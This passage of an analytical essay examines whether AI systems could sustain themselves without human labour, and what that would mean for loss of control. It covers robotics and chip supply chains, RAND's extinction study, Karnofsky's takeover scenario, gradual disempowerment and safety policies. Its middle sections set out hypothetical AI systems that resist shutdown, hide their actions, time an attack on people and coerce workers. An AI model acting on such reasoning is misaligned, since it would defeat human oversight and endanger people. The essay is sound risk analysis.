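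In an earlier paper, *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), University of Tokyo researcher Yamakawa lists 21 technologies that such systems would need, including self-repair, spare parts, energy supply and the management of hardware from manufacture to replacement. He concludes that complete independence could take more than a century at current levels of technology, though human help could make it much faster.

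The list of technologies is more useful than the date. Yamakawa asked language models to rate each technology's difficulty from 1 (months or a few years to solve) to 5 (possibly over a century). The models had no special knowledge of how fast chip making or robotics would improve, so their ratings mostly reflect what people had already written. The list also includes the ability to follow human ethics, which may be desirable but isn't needed for tasks such as running a power station.

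### Whether robots could do the physical work

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. Lee puts the chance of one within 20 years at less than 10%, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. Both agree that AI might be intelligent enough within a decade, so their debate is largely about robots.

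Cotra suspects the main reason humanoid robots are not yet useful is that the AI controlling them isn't good enough. If so, better software could make the existing designs useful very quickly. She compares them to self-driving cars, where the driving software was harder to develop than the car.

Lee thinks robot bodies are also a long way behind. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply the right force to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks arguing that robots lack the sensors to collect the touch data engineers would need to train them. Others reply that a robot can use different senses, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

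Lee himself weakened this objection when he said that cheap, reliable robots could be very valuable even with poor hands. People could redesign other machines to suit the robots, for example by fitting bigger knobs. Refitting an old factory this way would be a large job, but AI systems building new factories could design them for robots from the start.

Lee's stronger objection is that robots break down. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a person can work for decades and a cut finger heals by itself. He points partly to Starship, whose sidewalk robots were already delivering lunches successfully when he saw them six years earlier. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that maintenance costs and thin profits slowed it down.

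If a robot works for 100 hours between faults and another robot needs eight hours to fix each fault, repairs take up 8% of the robots' working time. If it breaks down every ten hours, they take up 80%. If faults are less than eight hours apart, the robots can't keep up with their own repairs. They would therefore have enough labour to handle weekly breakdowns, but spare parts could be harder to supply. If every weekly fault destroyed a motor, ten million robots would need more than 500 million new motors a year.

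The number of robots would also have to rise enormously. Lee expects that going from a working prototype with human abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots would take 10 to 20 years. Cotra asked whether extrapolating would be right if good robots existed and production was doubling every year.

If factories make 10,000 robots in the first year and double their output annually, they will have made about 10 million after ten years and 160 million after 14. If output triples annually, the total will pass 100 million in the tenth year. Cotra's forecast is therefore consistent with annual doubling if an AI population needs around 10 million robots, but not if it needs 100 million. These totals assume that the early robots are good enough to count and that none wear out.

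Lee accepts that manufacturers' costs become fairly predictable once mass production begins, but he is less confident about predicting reliability. He said that Waymo's driving software could handle 99% of situations ten years ago, but that it was very hard to forecast when it would reach 99.99%. Waymo now has working driverless cars, and he still expects it to be years before most taxis are driverless.

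### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings prevent a particular problem on a particular machine, and much of this knowledge may not be in any manual.

Cotra gave two reasons to think that AI could acquire the expertise needed to make chips. Chip makers have a financial incentive to train AI systems on this work before the experts leave. Future systems may also learn new tasks from very little data, so if something unexpected happened, they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

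The first of these replies answers much of Lee's thought experiment, because AI would probably enter the fabs while the experts were still there. It could observe thousands of repairs and ask engineers why they had changed a setting. But this would take time and need the company's cooperation. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told Cotra that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside organisations, which limits how quickly it can improve.

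Trial and error can also be slow in a fab, because an advanced wafer takes months to go through all the steps. If each experiment takes three months, an engineer who needs one result before choosing the next test can run only four a year. AI could run many experiments at once or test individual steps, but it would need spare machines and wafers, which an isolated industry might not have.

The problem is smaller for AI that takes over a working fab than for AI that has to restart an abandoned one. Machines that are already running produce data about what works, and new products can be compared with existing ones. Lee's example is therefore better evidence about recovery from a sudden collapse than about gradual automation.

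### Whether companies would automate the last jobs

Lee doubted that fabs would gain much by replacing their remaining workers. A company would save thousands of salaries, but the machines wouldn't necessarily make chips much faster. Collier pointed out that a shortage of trained people makes fabs difficult to build in the United States. Cotra added that TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced chips, can't supply as many as AI companies want, so those companies would pay well for anything that helped it expand.

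These incentives favour automating most of the work, but perhaps not all of it. Suppose a fab pays each of its 1,000 technicians $100,000 a year. Replacing 990 of them saves $99 million a year, and replacing the last ten saves only $1 million more. If the fab earns $10 billion a year, it loses more than $1 million in revenue for every hour it stands idle. Keeping those ten is therefore worthwhile if they prevent even one hour of downtime a year.

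Lee expects this pattern across the economy. Specialised machines, such as a robot bolted to the floor or a self-driving truck, may do 95–99% of a job more cheaply than a humanoid, while people bring parts, make repairs or unload the truck. He therefore treats humanoid robots as the main warning sign. If companies keep buying specialised machines and very few humanoids, he will conclude that people still have jobs that machines can't easily take over.

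Collier raised the related difficulty that a company can justify training AI for an advanced fab, but may not be able to justify it for each of the many thousands of suppliers the industry also depends on, some of which make cheap and obscure components. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve this. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but later a single kind of model learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time. If robots develop similarly, automating a valve factory won't require a separate research programme.

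This is plausible, but Cotra is describing a kind of robot that does not exist yet. Her examples of progress are modest. In the debate, she mentioned Google DeepMind videos of robots coping with slight disturbances in their surroundings. She also said she would move her forecast later if the technology did not improve over the next couple of years.

If such robots became cheaper and more reliable than people, companies would profit from replacing the last ten technicians too. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years after that. AI companies like new technology, and they could buy or build their own suppliers if the existing ones were slow to automate. She may be right about AI companies and fabs, but the claim is less convincing for copper mines and electricity networks, which have many other customers and are too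 large for an AI company to take over easily.

### How many people an AI population needs

Complete self-sufficiency is a very late milestone, and Cotra thinks a weaker one may matter more to governments. She asks how many people it takes to sustain a given population of AI systems, and guesses that the number for 2026 is tens of millions. Lee agrees, but neither offers a calculation, and Cotra calls for someone to map the whole supply chain and track how the number changes.

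The number of people AI systems need is hard to estimate, partly because it depends on the period considered. A data centre with its own power supply might need only its staff and a few suppliers to get through the next month. Over ten years it would also need people to make servers, chips and power equipment, and those people need food, hospitals and roads. The number also depends on whether the AI population is growing or only replacing what breaks.

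Cotra thinks the danger changes once AI systems need only thousands or hundreds of people, because a small group, willing or coerced, would then be enough. She imagines them doing unskilled work, wearing head cameras and earpieces so that AI could direct them, while millions of robots do everything else. Lee agrees that AI might be able to direct people this way a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he thinks it would still need far more than a few thousand people, and guesses tens of millions.

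Reducing the number of people AI systems need from tens of millions to thousands would require automating almost all of the work those people do. If 30 million people do the work now and machines take over 99% of it, 300,000 people are still needed. To reduce that number to 3,000, machines would have to do 99.99% of the work. The same gap between 99% and 99.99% made self-driving cars so hard to forecast.

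More people are needed because the work is spread across many places. Lee gave the example of a mine in Chile, where somebody has to be on site to do whatever the robots can't. If the supply chain had 20,000 mines, factories, power stations and ports, and each needed one person on duty at all times, covering every hour of the week would take about five people per site, or 100,000 in all, even if each had almost nothing to do. Travelling repair crews could reduce this number if the sites could wait a day or two for help.

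Counting people also leaves out how hard each one is to replace. A person who can follow instructions through an earpiece is easy to replace, whereas only a few hundred people might know how to repair a certain lithography machine. An AI population that needed 5,000 specialists with skills this rare could be more dependent than one that needed 50,000 labourers.

### Simpler chips and shorter supply chains

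Today's supply chain may be much more complicated than a self-sufficient AI population would need. Manufacturers use thousands of specialised suppliers because this lets them make enormous quantities of chips quickly and cheaply. AI systems whose only goal was to survive could use slower and more expensive methods.

Lithography is the most obvious candidate. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print patterns on more than 100 wafers an hour and are among the most complicated machines sold. An electron-beam machine, which draws the pattern directly on the wafer, is much simpler but far too slow for ordinary mass production.

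Suppose that an electron-beam machine takes a day to draw one layer, that a chip has 60 layers, and that each wafer yields 60 large chips. One machine would then make an average of one chip a day. An AI population with a million chips and a 1% annual failure rate could replace its losses with fewer than 30 of these machines. At a 9% failure rate, it would need about 250. To double its stock within a year, it would need about 2,700 for the new chips alone. Slow methods are therefore much better suited to survival than to rapid growth.

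An AI population that replaced the lithography machine would still need the rest of the fab's inputs and equipment, including very pure silicon, clean rooms, etching equipment and dozens of chemicals. It could relax some of these requirements by making older types of chip with larger features, but then it would need more chips and more electricity to do the same work. If a simpler chip did a tenth as much computing for the same power, matching a million modern chips would take ten million simpler ones and ten times the electricity.

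Salvage could postpone the need for a chip factory. If people disappeared, their phones, cars and computers would remain, and Zhou and Freeman's tests showed that small AI models can run on cheap household devices. A few robots might also build others from old motors and metal. But robots made from scrap would probably be less precise and reliable than the originals, and the work would wear out the robots that built them. Salvage would help only if AI systems learned to make new parts before the old ones ran out.

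A shorter supply chain would also reduce the number of people AI systems needed. If the 20,000 sites in the earlier example became 1,000, with five people at each, the total would be 5,000. That is within the range that worries Cotra, even though every site would still need human help. Someone, or some AI system, would have to design a complete industry that used far fewer materials and components, and NASA's planners and Ellery both found that the last few components were the hardest to eliminate.

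## Why self-sufficiency matters to arguments about loss of control

As long as AI systems need people to keep them running, those people can stop them by refusing to work. The fewer people the systems need, the easier it is to pay, deceive or threaten all of them, and if they need nobody, a refusal has no effect. The full argument that self-sufficiency could lead to loss of control has four premises:

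1. People can now stop AI systems by withholding electricity, parts or labour.
2. A system with long-term goals has a reason to prevent people from stopping it.
3. A self-sufficient system would not need anything that people could withhold.
4. Replication would give the system greater numbers and spare copies, which would make force less likely to work.

If all four are true, people would have to rely on the system to keep obeying them. If it stopped, they might have no way to regain control.

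### How people could stop AI systems today

How quickly people could affect AI systems by withholding supplies varies greatly with the supply. Cutting off electricity would stop most data centres within days, but their chips could last for years without replacements. A chip embargo could therefore limit how fast an AI population grew but would be almost useless in an emergency.

Nobody controls all of these supplies. A government that wanted to shut down every large data centre would have to find them, persuade or force many companies and other governments to help, and accept losing the services that ran there. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) mentions kill switches as one possible safeguard against rogue AI agents. A kill switch would save time, but it would not affect copies running on computers it isn't connected to. The first premise is therefore true of today's AI systems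 only if people notice the danger and can agree to act.

### Whether an AI system would resist

The usual support for the second premise comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In 2008 he argued that a robot built only to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being switched off, try to copy itself to other machines, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. The robot can't win games while it is off, and more computing power would help it win more. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence.

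The argument applies less well to a system with limited goals. For example, a system that only has to book a flight by Friday would gain nothing from owning mines or factories. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, says it is not obvious that even a transformative AI system would have long-term goals, and that a system without them would have less reason to seize resources.

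A system with a reason to avoid shutdown may have no reason to become self-sufficient. A program that earned enough to pay its server bills could run for years in rented data centres, and it would benefit from a healthy human economy. Building mines and factories would be slower, more expensive and much easier to notice. A system would have reason to prefer independence only if it expected people to turn against it and did not expect being useful or staying hidden to protect it.

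An industry could become self-sufficient without any AI system seeking it. Companies may automate their factories to save money, and much of the work would already be done if a system later had a reason to resist shutdown.

### Orders, force and spare copies

People could still give orders to machines that no longer needed supplies from them, as NASA planned to do with its lunar factory. But orders would not help if the machines had stopped following them, which is what people worry about when they discuss loss of control.

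People could still use force. Power stations and chip factories are large and can't move, so an army could destroy them even if they ran without human workers. Replication could make this harder, depending on what each copy can do by itself.

Suppose an attack has a 95% chance of destroying each site, independently of the others. If there are 50 identical sites, each able to rebuild the whole system, there is about a 92% chance that at least one survives. If the 50 sites are instead ten mines, ten power stations, ten chip factories, ten motor factories and ten data centres, and the system needs at least one of each, it has only about a 1% chance of surviving.

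The fourth premise is therefore true of complete replicators, such as bacteria or the molecular machines that Drexler imagined. It is much less true of an industry made up of specialised factories, which would have to duplicate every essential kind of site many times over. Software copies are somewhere in between, because they can spread quickly among existing computers, but a power cut could stop thousands of them at once.

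People might also hesitate to use force against an industry that supplied their own food and electricity.

### Dependence as a restraint

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI system could be as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts replies that in a society like today's, this would be suicide for the AI, because nobody would be left to run the power stations or replace broken hardware. AI Impacts estimates that a GPU lasts five to seven years. That is probably an underestimate for well-kept modern chips, but most power supplies would fail much sooner.

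A very capable system might be able to learn all the jobs it could not yet do. But unless it had practised them, its future would depend on untested skills, and AI Impacts argues that people would notice it practising. It is much easier to tell whether a superintelligent system is making semiconductors or maintaining its own electricity grid than whether it is lying about its goals.

One reply is that the system could act before it has a complete industry, as long as it expects to build one before its existing machines wear out. If people were gone, homes and offices would stop using electricity, and the system could take the fuel, solar panels and spare parts left behind. It would still need enough robots to start with and a power source that kept working while they started building.

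Waiting also has risks for an AI system, because people might discover its intentions or replace it with a different model. Suppose it has a 50% chance of rebuilding the necessary industry if it acts now, and a 95% chance if it waits ten years without being stopped. If people have a 5% chance of stopping it each year, waiting gives it a 57% chance overall, so waiting is better. If the yearly risk is 10%, waiting gives it only a 33% chance, so acting now is better. Dependence is therefore a weaker restraint on a system that expects people to shut it down soon.

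A commenter on the AI Impacts post agreed that an AI system seeking power would need people for at least some time, but said the interesting question was how long. The commenter thought the post overstated the obstacles because it included no serious attempt to solve them from the AI's side.

An AI system might also keep the necessary workers alive and bargain with them or coerce them. AI Impacts answers that the system would need the cooperation of everyone with the relevant skills, who are scattered around the world, and that this would be much harder than persuading a small, chosen group. Getting their cooperation may be easier than this suggests, because most of these people already do the work for wages, and a technician who repairs a turbine seldom knows who uses the electricity. But an AI system that relied on these workers would have a reason not to kill them, even if it could rule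 them.

Finally, a system might not value its own survival. AI Impacts accepts that this is possible and compares it to murder-suicide. It considers such a system less of a problem than one that kills to gain power, since a system without long-term goals has less reason to want everyone dead. A system could also overestimate its own abilities, in which case its dependence on people would not restrain it.

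Another weakness of the claim that people would notice a rehearsal is that they might be paying for it. Chip makers and electricity companies have commercial reasons to let AI systems practise their work, so a system would not have to hide the practice. In a paper on robotics and advanced AI, RAND raises the possibility that millions of robots could be only "a software update away" from serving hostile AI systems, though it expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most contexts. An observer could not tell from watching robots run a chip factory whether the AI controlling them was loyal.

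### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025, three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tried to work out how AI could cause human extinction. They asked only whether an AI system could succeed, not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove it.

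The team considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet. It concluded that even a war using all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, because people live in so many places. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the planet. To cause extinction, an AI system would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not say whether this was likely but did not rule it out.

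RAND researchers found that enough of certain powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), their report calls this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of the team's hypothesis, but says AI's role is unclear.

Vermeer writes that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction:

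- an objective to do so
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions
- the ability to keep operating without people

The last requirement exists because the system would have to keep working after society began to collapse. If a disease killed most people, for example, somebody or something would still have to find the survivors. By then, according to the report as quoted in The Sociable, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

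This reasoning is convincing for diseases but less so for greenhouse gases. Vermeer says the gases involved last for hundreds or thousands of years, so once an AI system had released enough of them, the planet would keep heating up even if every computer stopped. The system would need working industry until then, but people could run that industry. The Sociable's separate list of requirements for this scenario does not include operating without people, so the claim that extinction always requires all four abilities seems too strong.

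The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to humanity's survival, objected that an advanced AI system need not limit itself to the three methods the study's team had chosen. It also thought an AI system could hire or deceive people to do jobs that the team assumed would require capable robots.

The Observatory's main objection was that those who seize power rarely do it by killing everybody. As an example, it cited the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the population. The Observatory argued that once an AI system was in control, it could cause extinction later by any means and over any length of time.

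The Rotterdam figure makes conquest look too easy, because the bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion by a large army. An AI system would need some comparable force, or enough people willing to fight for it. The objection does not refute RAND's findings, because RAND deliberately studied extinction. But the Observatory is right that an AI system could take power first and become self-sufficient afterwards. The Germans could rule Dutch workers without replacing them, and they wanted the workers' output.

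### Which outcomes require self-sufficiency

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* separates outcomes that writers often treat together. An AI system could rule by enslaving people, or kill everyone and itself, without any robots. To rule a world without people, it would need an industry that ran without them. The table extends this distinction to less extreme outcomes.

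| Outcome | Who would keep the machines running | Is self-sufficiency necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| AI copies spread beyond their developer's control | The owners of the computers and their suppliers | No |
| AI systems rule people by force, deception or bargaining | People | No |
| AI kills everyone and then stops working | Nobody | No |
| AI kills everyone and continues | Machines | Yes, at once or before existing equipment fails |
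| People gradually lose influence | Mostly machines, with some people | No, but machines must replace most workers |
| A small group rules through an automated economy | Mostly machines, with some loyal people | No, but machines must replace most workers and soldiers |

Only one of these outcomes strictly requires self-sufficient AI. Axios lists five abilities that AI would have to improve greatly before it could cause loss of control, and neither running a mine nor making chips is among them. The five are planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

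Self-sufficiency still affects how long the other outcomes would last. A system that ruled people but needed their labour would be vulnerable to strikes and sabotage, and would have a reason to keep its workers fed. If it later built an industry that could replace its workers, they would lose that protection.

The same post describes a system that rules one country through human figureheads and builds robots there before attacking the others. Its guess is that building the robots might take around a year, but it also says the industry would have to grow to about the size of the world economy. A country with 5% of world output would have to double its industry more than four times to reach that size. At Binder's estimate of roughly one doubling a year, this would take at least four years, plus the time needed to get started. The post acknowledges such an industry would be difficult to hide,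 and over several years other governments would have many chances to find it.

### Could AI systems without bodies defeat humanity?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder now called Coefficient Giving, argued in 2022 that AI systems could defeat humanity even if they had no bodies and were no more intelligent than people. He defined defeat as killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He assumed that the systems would cooperate with one another and did not address why they would want to defeat humanity.

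Karnofsky argued that whoever trained the first human-level AI model could run a great many copies of it, because training a model takes far more computing than running it. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ calculations and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ a second. The computing used for training could then provide 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, enough to run about 317 million copies for a year. That is equivalent to more than 6% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers.

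A reader objected that the developer might have spent everything on training. Karnofsky replied that investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay at least as much again once it had succeeded.

He accepted that people could shut down the main data centres if the danger became obvious. The AI systems in his scenario would therefore need what he called a headquarters, a property where they could run servers and factories without interference. They might recruit people to buy it for them or make deals with a government. They might also stay on a company's servers and pretend to do its work. From there they could design weapons and build robots until they were strong enough to fight.

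People would do much of the early work in this plan. They would sign contracts, supply the electricity and make the chips, often without knowing whom they were helping. The AI systems would gain some resource independence by owning property and having allies, even though they made almost nothing themselves.

This leaves them more exposed than one would expect from Karnofsky's numbers. An H100 chip does roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so 317 million copies would need about 32 million H100s, which would use more than 20 gigawatts of electricity. He was imagining computers from about 2036, which would use less power, but even then nobody could run that many copies in a hidden building. Most of them would have to stay in ordinary data centres, doing useful work and waiting for an opportunity.

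The assumption that AI systems would cooperate is also doubtful. Systems with slightly different goals might compete or report one another, and people could take advantage of this. Karnofsky thought it reasonably likely that AI systems would find it easier to coordinate with each other than with people, because developers would probably train them in very similar ways. But unlike a civil war, which divides people, an AI takeover attempt would give almost everyone a reason to unite against it.

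If Karnofsky is right, AI systems could win a conflict before they were self-sufficient. They would then have a strong reason to keep people working until machines could do their jobs, so enslavement or containment would be a more likely first result than extinction.

### How people could lose influence without a rebellion

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system ever plotted against them. It says that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests reasonably well partly because they could not function without human work. If machines did that work, one of the main reasons to take account of what people want would disappear.

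In the economy, this influence comes from earning and spending. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies produce mainly what people want because people have wages to spend. If most income went to the owners of AI systems, or to AI systems that in effect owned themselves, companies would have less reason to make things for everyone else.

Nobody has to intend this outcome. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to a faster competitor that lets AI decide. Workers who expect machines to take over a profession may stop training for it, which makes automation more attractive. Governments that want to slow the process may fear falling behind their rivals.

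Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may get richer while their share of economic power shrinks. For example, suppose people control an income of 100 that grows by 5% a year, while AI systems control an income of 10 that doubles every two years. After ten years, people have 163 and the AI systems have 320. People are much richer, but their share has fallen from 91% to 34%.

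In the absolute form, people struggle to meet basic needs. AI-run companies might outbid them for land, energy and materials, and businesses might stop maintaining the supply chains that people rely on. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

Redistribution could prevent poverty but make people dependent on the government for their living. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would no longer need people's taxes, so they would have less to bargain with if it cut the payments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that protecting people in one area can in this way make them more vulnerable in another.

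Their historical evidence comes partly from "rentier states", governments funded by income such as oil revenue that rely less on taxing their citizens. Such governments can use the money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal. In South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, the need for educated workers helped bring about democracy.

This evidence supports a tendency rather than a rule. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Retired people in many rich countries pay little tax on wages and do not serve in the army, yet governments work hard to win their votes. But every state so far has depended on human officials, police and soldiers, so history cannot show whether voting rights would survive if nobody's work were necessary.

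Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out organised resistance. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it. Their society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often fought over new technologies and changed how they developed. He expects the anticipation of very advanced AI to cause major social conflict, possibly before the technology arrives.

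Jedlička expects people to react early, which would make the gradual scenario less likely. This is a good objection to treating the outcome as inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues discuss whether people would notice and coordinate, but they mostly explain why this might fail. Their argument is stronger about late resistance than about early resistance. Strikes, tax revolts and soldiers' refusals to follow orders all work because somebody needs the people taking part, so resistance would have the best chance while companies and governments still depended on human labour.

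Gradual disempowerment would not require complete self-sufficiency. A supply chain might still depend on 100,000 specialists, who would keep considerable bargaining power while billions of other people lost theirs. Those specialists could in principle stop the machines, but might have little reason to if they were well paid.

### A small group with an automated economy

Binder is concerned about who would own the machines. He argues that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has helped make rulers accountable. He writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". The AI systems in this scenario might obey their owners perfectly.

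Automation would also change the balance of power between countries. An automated economy could make weapons without workers and would need fewer and fewer soldiers to use them, so a country with a small population could become a major military power. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year lead over an otherwise equal rival would produce four times as much. It might then defeat the rival before the rival caught up.

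Dictators have always needed other people to enforce their orders. Suppose a ruler of 20 million people needs one police officer or soldier for every 200 people, or 100,000 officers and soldiers. If enough of them refuse to fire on a crowd, the ruler may fall. If machines replace 99% of them, the ruler needs only 1,000 people, and can choose them for their loyalty and pay them extremely well. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could help a government predict protests and break them up before they grow.

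Such a ruler would not need a complete industrial base. Oil states buy most of their weapons and machinery from abroad, and an automated state could buy its chips the same way. Its suppliers could then put pressure on it by refusing to sell, unless they were afraid of it or it had stockpiled enough to manage without them. An automated state that made everything itself would be free of this pressure as well as pressure from its own population.

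This would not count as loss of control under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s definition, because somebody could still halt the machines. The difference might be small for everyone else, who would face an industry and a security force that did not need them and that they could not switch off.

Binder does not think this outcome is inevitable. He expects that within about a decade of full automation, the same machines could give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American, and he thinks the main obstacles are political. A ruler would also take a risk by replacing soldiers with robots, because nobody would be left to defend the ruler if the robots stopped obeying.

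## Rules, safety thresholds and what could be monitored

If the need for human workers and suppliers restrains AI systems and their owners, governments have a reason to set limits before that need disappears and to track how fast it is shrinking. International statements, European rules and AI companies' policies have dealt mainly with software that copies itself.

### Red lines against replication

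Scientists from China and Western countries proposed "red lines" for AI at an International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meeting in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that AI systems should be unable to copy or improve themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance". This applies to both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. Another red line forbids an AI system from taking actions that "unduly increase its power and influence", which is the closest the statement comes to addressing resource acquisition. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that senior Chinese officials reacted enthusiastically, but the consensus statement is not binding on any government.

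Whether a model has already crossed the line depends on how the line is worded. In the Fudan experiments, researchers told models to copy themselves and then did not intervene. The models had human approval but no assistance, so on a literal reading of a rule that requires both, they crossed it. The World Economic Forum (2025) prefers to rule out "unauthorized self-replication", which would not cover these experiments because, as BGR (2025) pointed out, the models only followed orders. This narrower wording is more reasonable but harder to enforce in advance, because a tester can measure whether a model is able to copy itself but can't easily show that it will never do so without permission.

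Neither wording clearly covers factories. An AI system that directs robots to build more robots is copying the robots, not itself, unless we count the whole industry as one system. The red line on power could apply if the AI system acquired the factory on its own initiative, but probably not if a company built the factory and put the system in charge. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) lists "autonomous control of critical infrastructure" as a separate area for red lines, which might cover an AI-run electricity grid but not an AI-run motor factory. Participants in the discussions behind it did not fully agree on specific limits.

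The Beijing scientists wanted governments to register the largest AI models, and to let countries trade freely only if their rules met a common standard. Losing access to world markets is a serious threat to a country that needs imports, but it would matter much less to one whose automated industry made everything. The standard would therefore have to take effect before any country had such an industry.

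### The European code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines loss of control broadly and lists self-replication as a possible source. AI companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

The code requires these companies, when they look for serious risks, to consider whether a model has "capabilities to self-replicate", whether it can control physical systems, and whether it has access to computing power or critical infrastructure. It sets no limit on how well a model may replicate itself. The companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk and then decide whether to go ahead.

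It is stricter about the weights of unreleased models. Companies must keep a register of every device that stores them and set up alerts for copying to devices they do not manage. If a model's involvement leads to a serious security breach, such as the model copying its own weights out of secure storage, the company must report it within five days of learning of it. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

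Five days might be soon enough for a slow replicator, because a population that doubled every three days would roughly triple in that time. But in Palisade's simulation, one copy became 13,000 in twelve hours. The rule on weights also does little about open-weight models, which are not in secure storage, though a company might still have to report a cyberattack by such a model.

The code has no provision specifically for robot factories or automated chip plants. Its safety chapter is addressed to model providers, and a manufacturer would not become one by using somebody else's model to run a factory without workers.

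### How AI companies treat replication

The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all included replication among their original thresholds, then reduced its importance.

| Company | Original treatment | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Part of a tracked category called model autonomy (2023) | A research category with no threshold (2025) |
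| Anthropic | Part of a threshold for stricter safeguards (2023) | Replaced by a checkpoint for autonomy that leads to more tests (2024) |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold for acquiring resources and running more copies (2024) | Removed as a separate threshold (2025) |

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" as a research category. OpenAI uses this label for areas where it sees a possibility of severe harm but is still working out how the harm might happen and how to test for it. The framework requires specific safeguards when a model reaches the threshold in a separate group of tracked categories, so a model that learned to replicate would not need extra safeguards for that reason alone.

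In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that it is hopeless to defend only against dangers one can describe in detail, especially with autonomous replication. He has a point, since a capable program might spread in a way nobody thought to test. But a company also needs a measurable sign that a model has become dangerous, because a threshold nobody can test gives it no reason to act at any particular time.

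OpenAI's threshold for hacking partly fills the gap. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified its Astra model as "Critical", meaning that with the right tools and access it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. A program with that ability could break into other people's computers, which is one of the hardest parts of replication. The threshold would not cover a program that spread by renting computers legitimately.

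OpenAI may change this again. It said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but it still applied the existing one to Astra two weeks later. In a separate document published in May, OpenAI (2026) explains how it assesses loss of control under European and Californian rules.

Reaching Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint leads to further evaluation but does not automatically require stricter safeguards. In February 2026, the company rewrote its whole policy around regular risk reports. Google DeepMind (2025) defined its remaining thresholds more precisely after removing the one on replication. In April 2026, it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains.

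The companies have paid more attention to AI that does AI research. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the legislation might include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

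This emphasis makes sense if a system that improves itself could soon learn to replicate. But in Palisade's tests, models became much better at copying software after companies had begun to weaken these thresholds.

None of the thresholds in the table concerns physical self-sufficiency. An AI company can test its own model, but whether AI systems could survive without people depends mostly on mines, factories and robots that belong to others. Somebody would have to monitor those separately.

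### What could be measured

In their debate, Ajeya Cotra and Lee named several things they would watch. Cotra wants to know how many people could die today without affecting AI systems, and how much of the physical work machines already do at the chip maker TSMC. No single organisation has all the figures needed to answer these questions.

| Indicator | Who holds the data | A more informative version |
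|---|---|---|
| People needed to sustain AI systems | Employers, statistical offices | The fewest who could keep each essential site running, by skill |
| Automation of each supply link | Mine, factory and power-station operators | How long each link can run with nobody present |
| Robot output and doubling time | Robot makers, trade associations | Working robots, and hours of human labour per robot |
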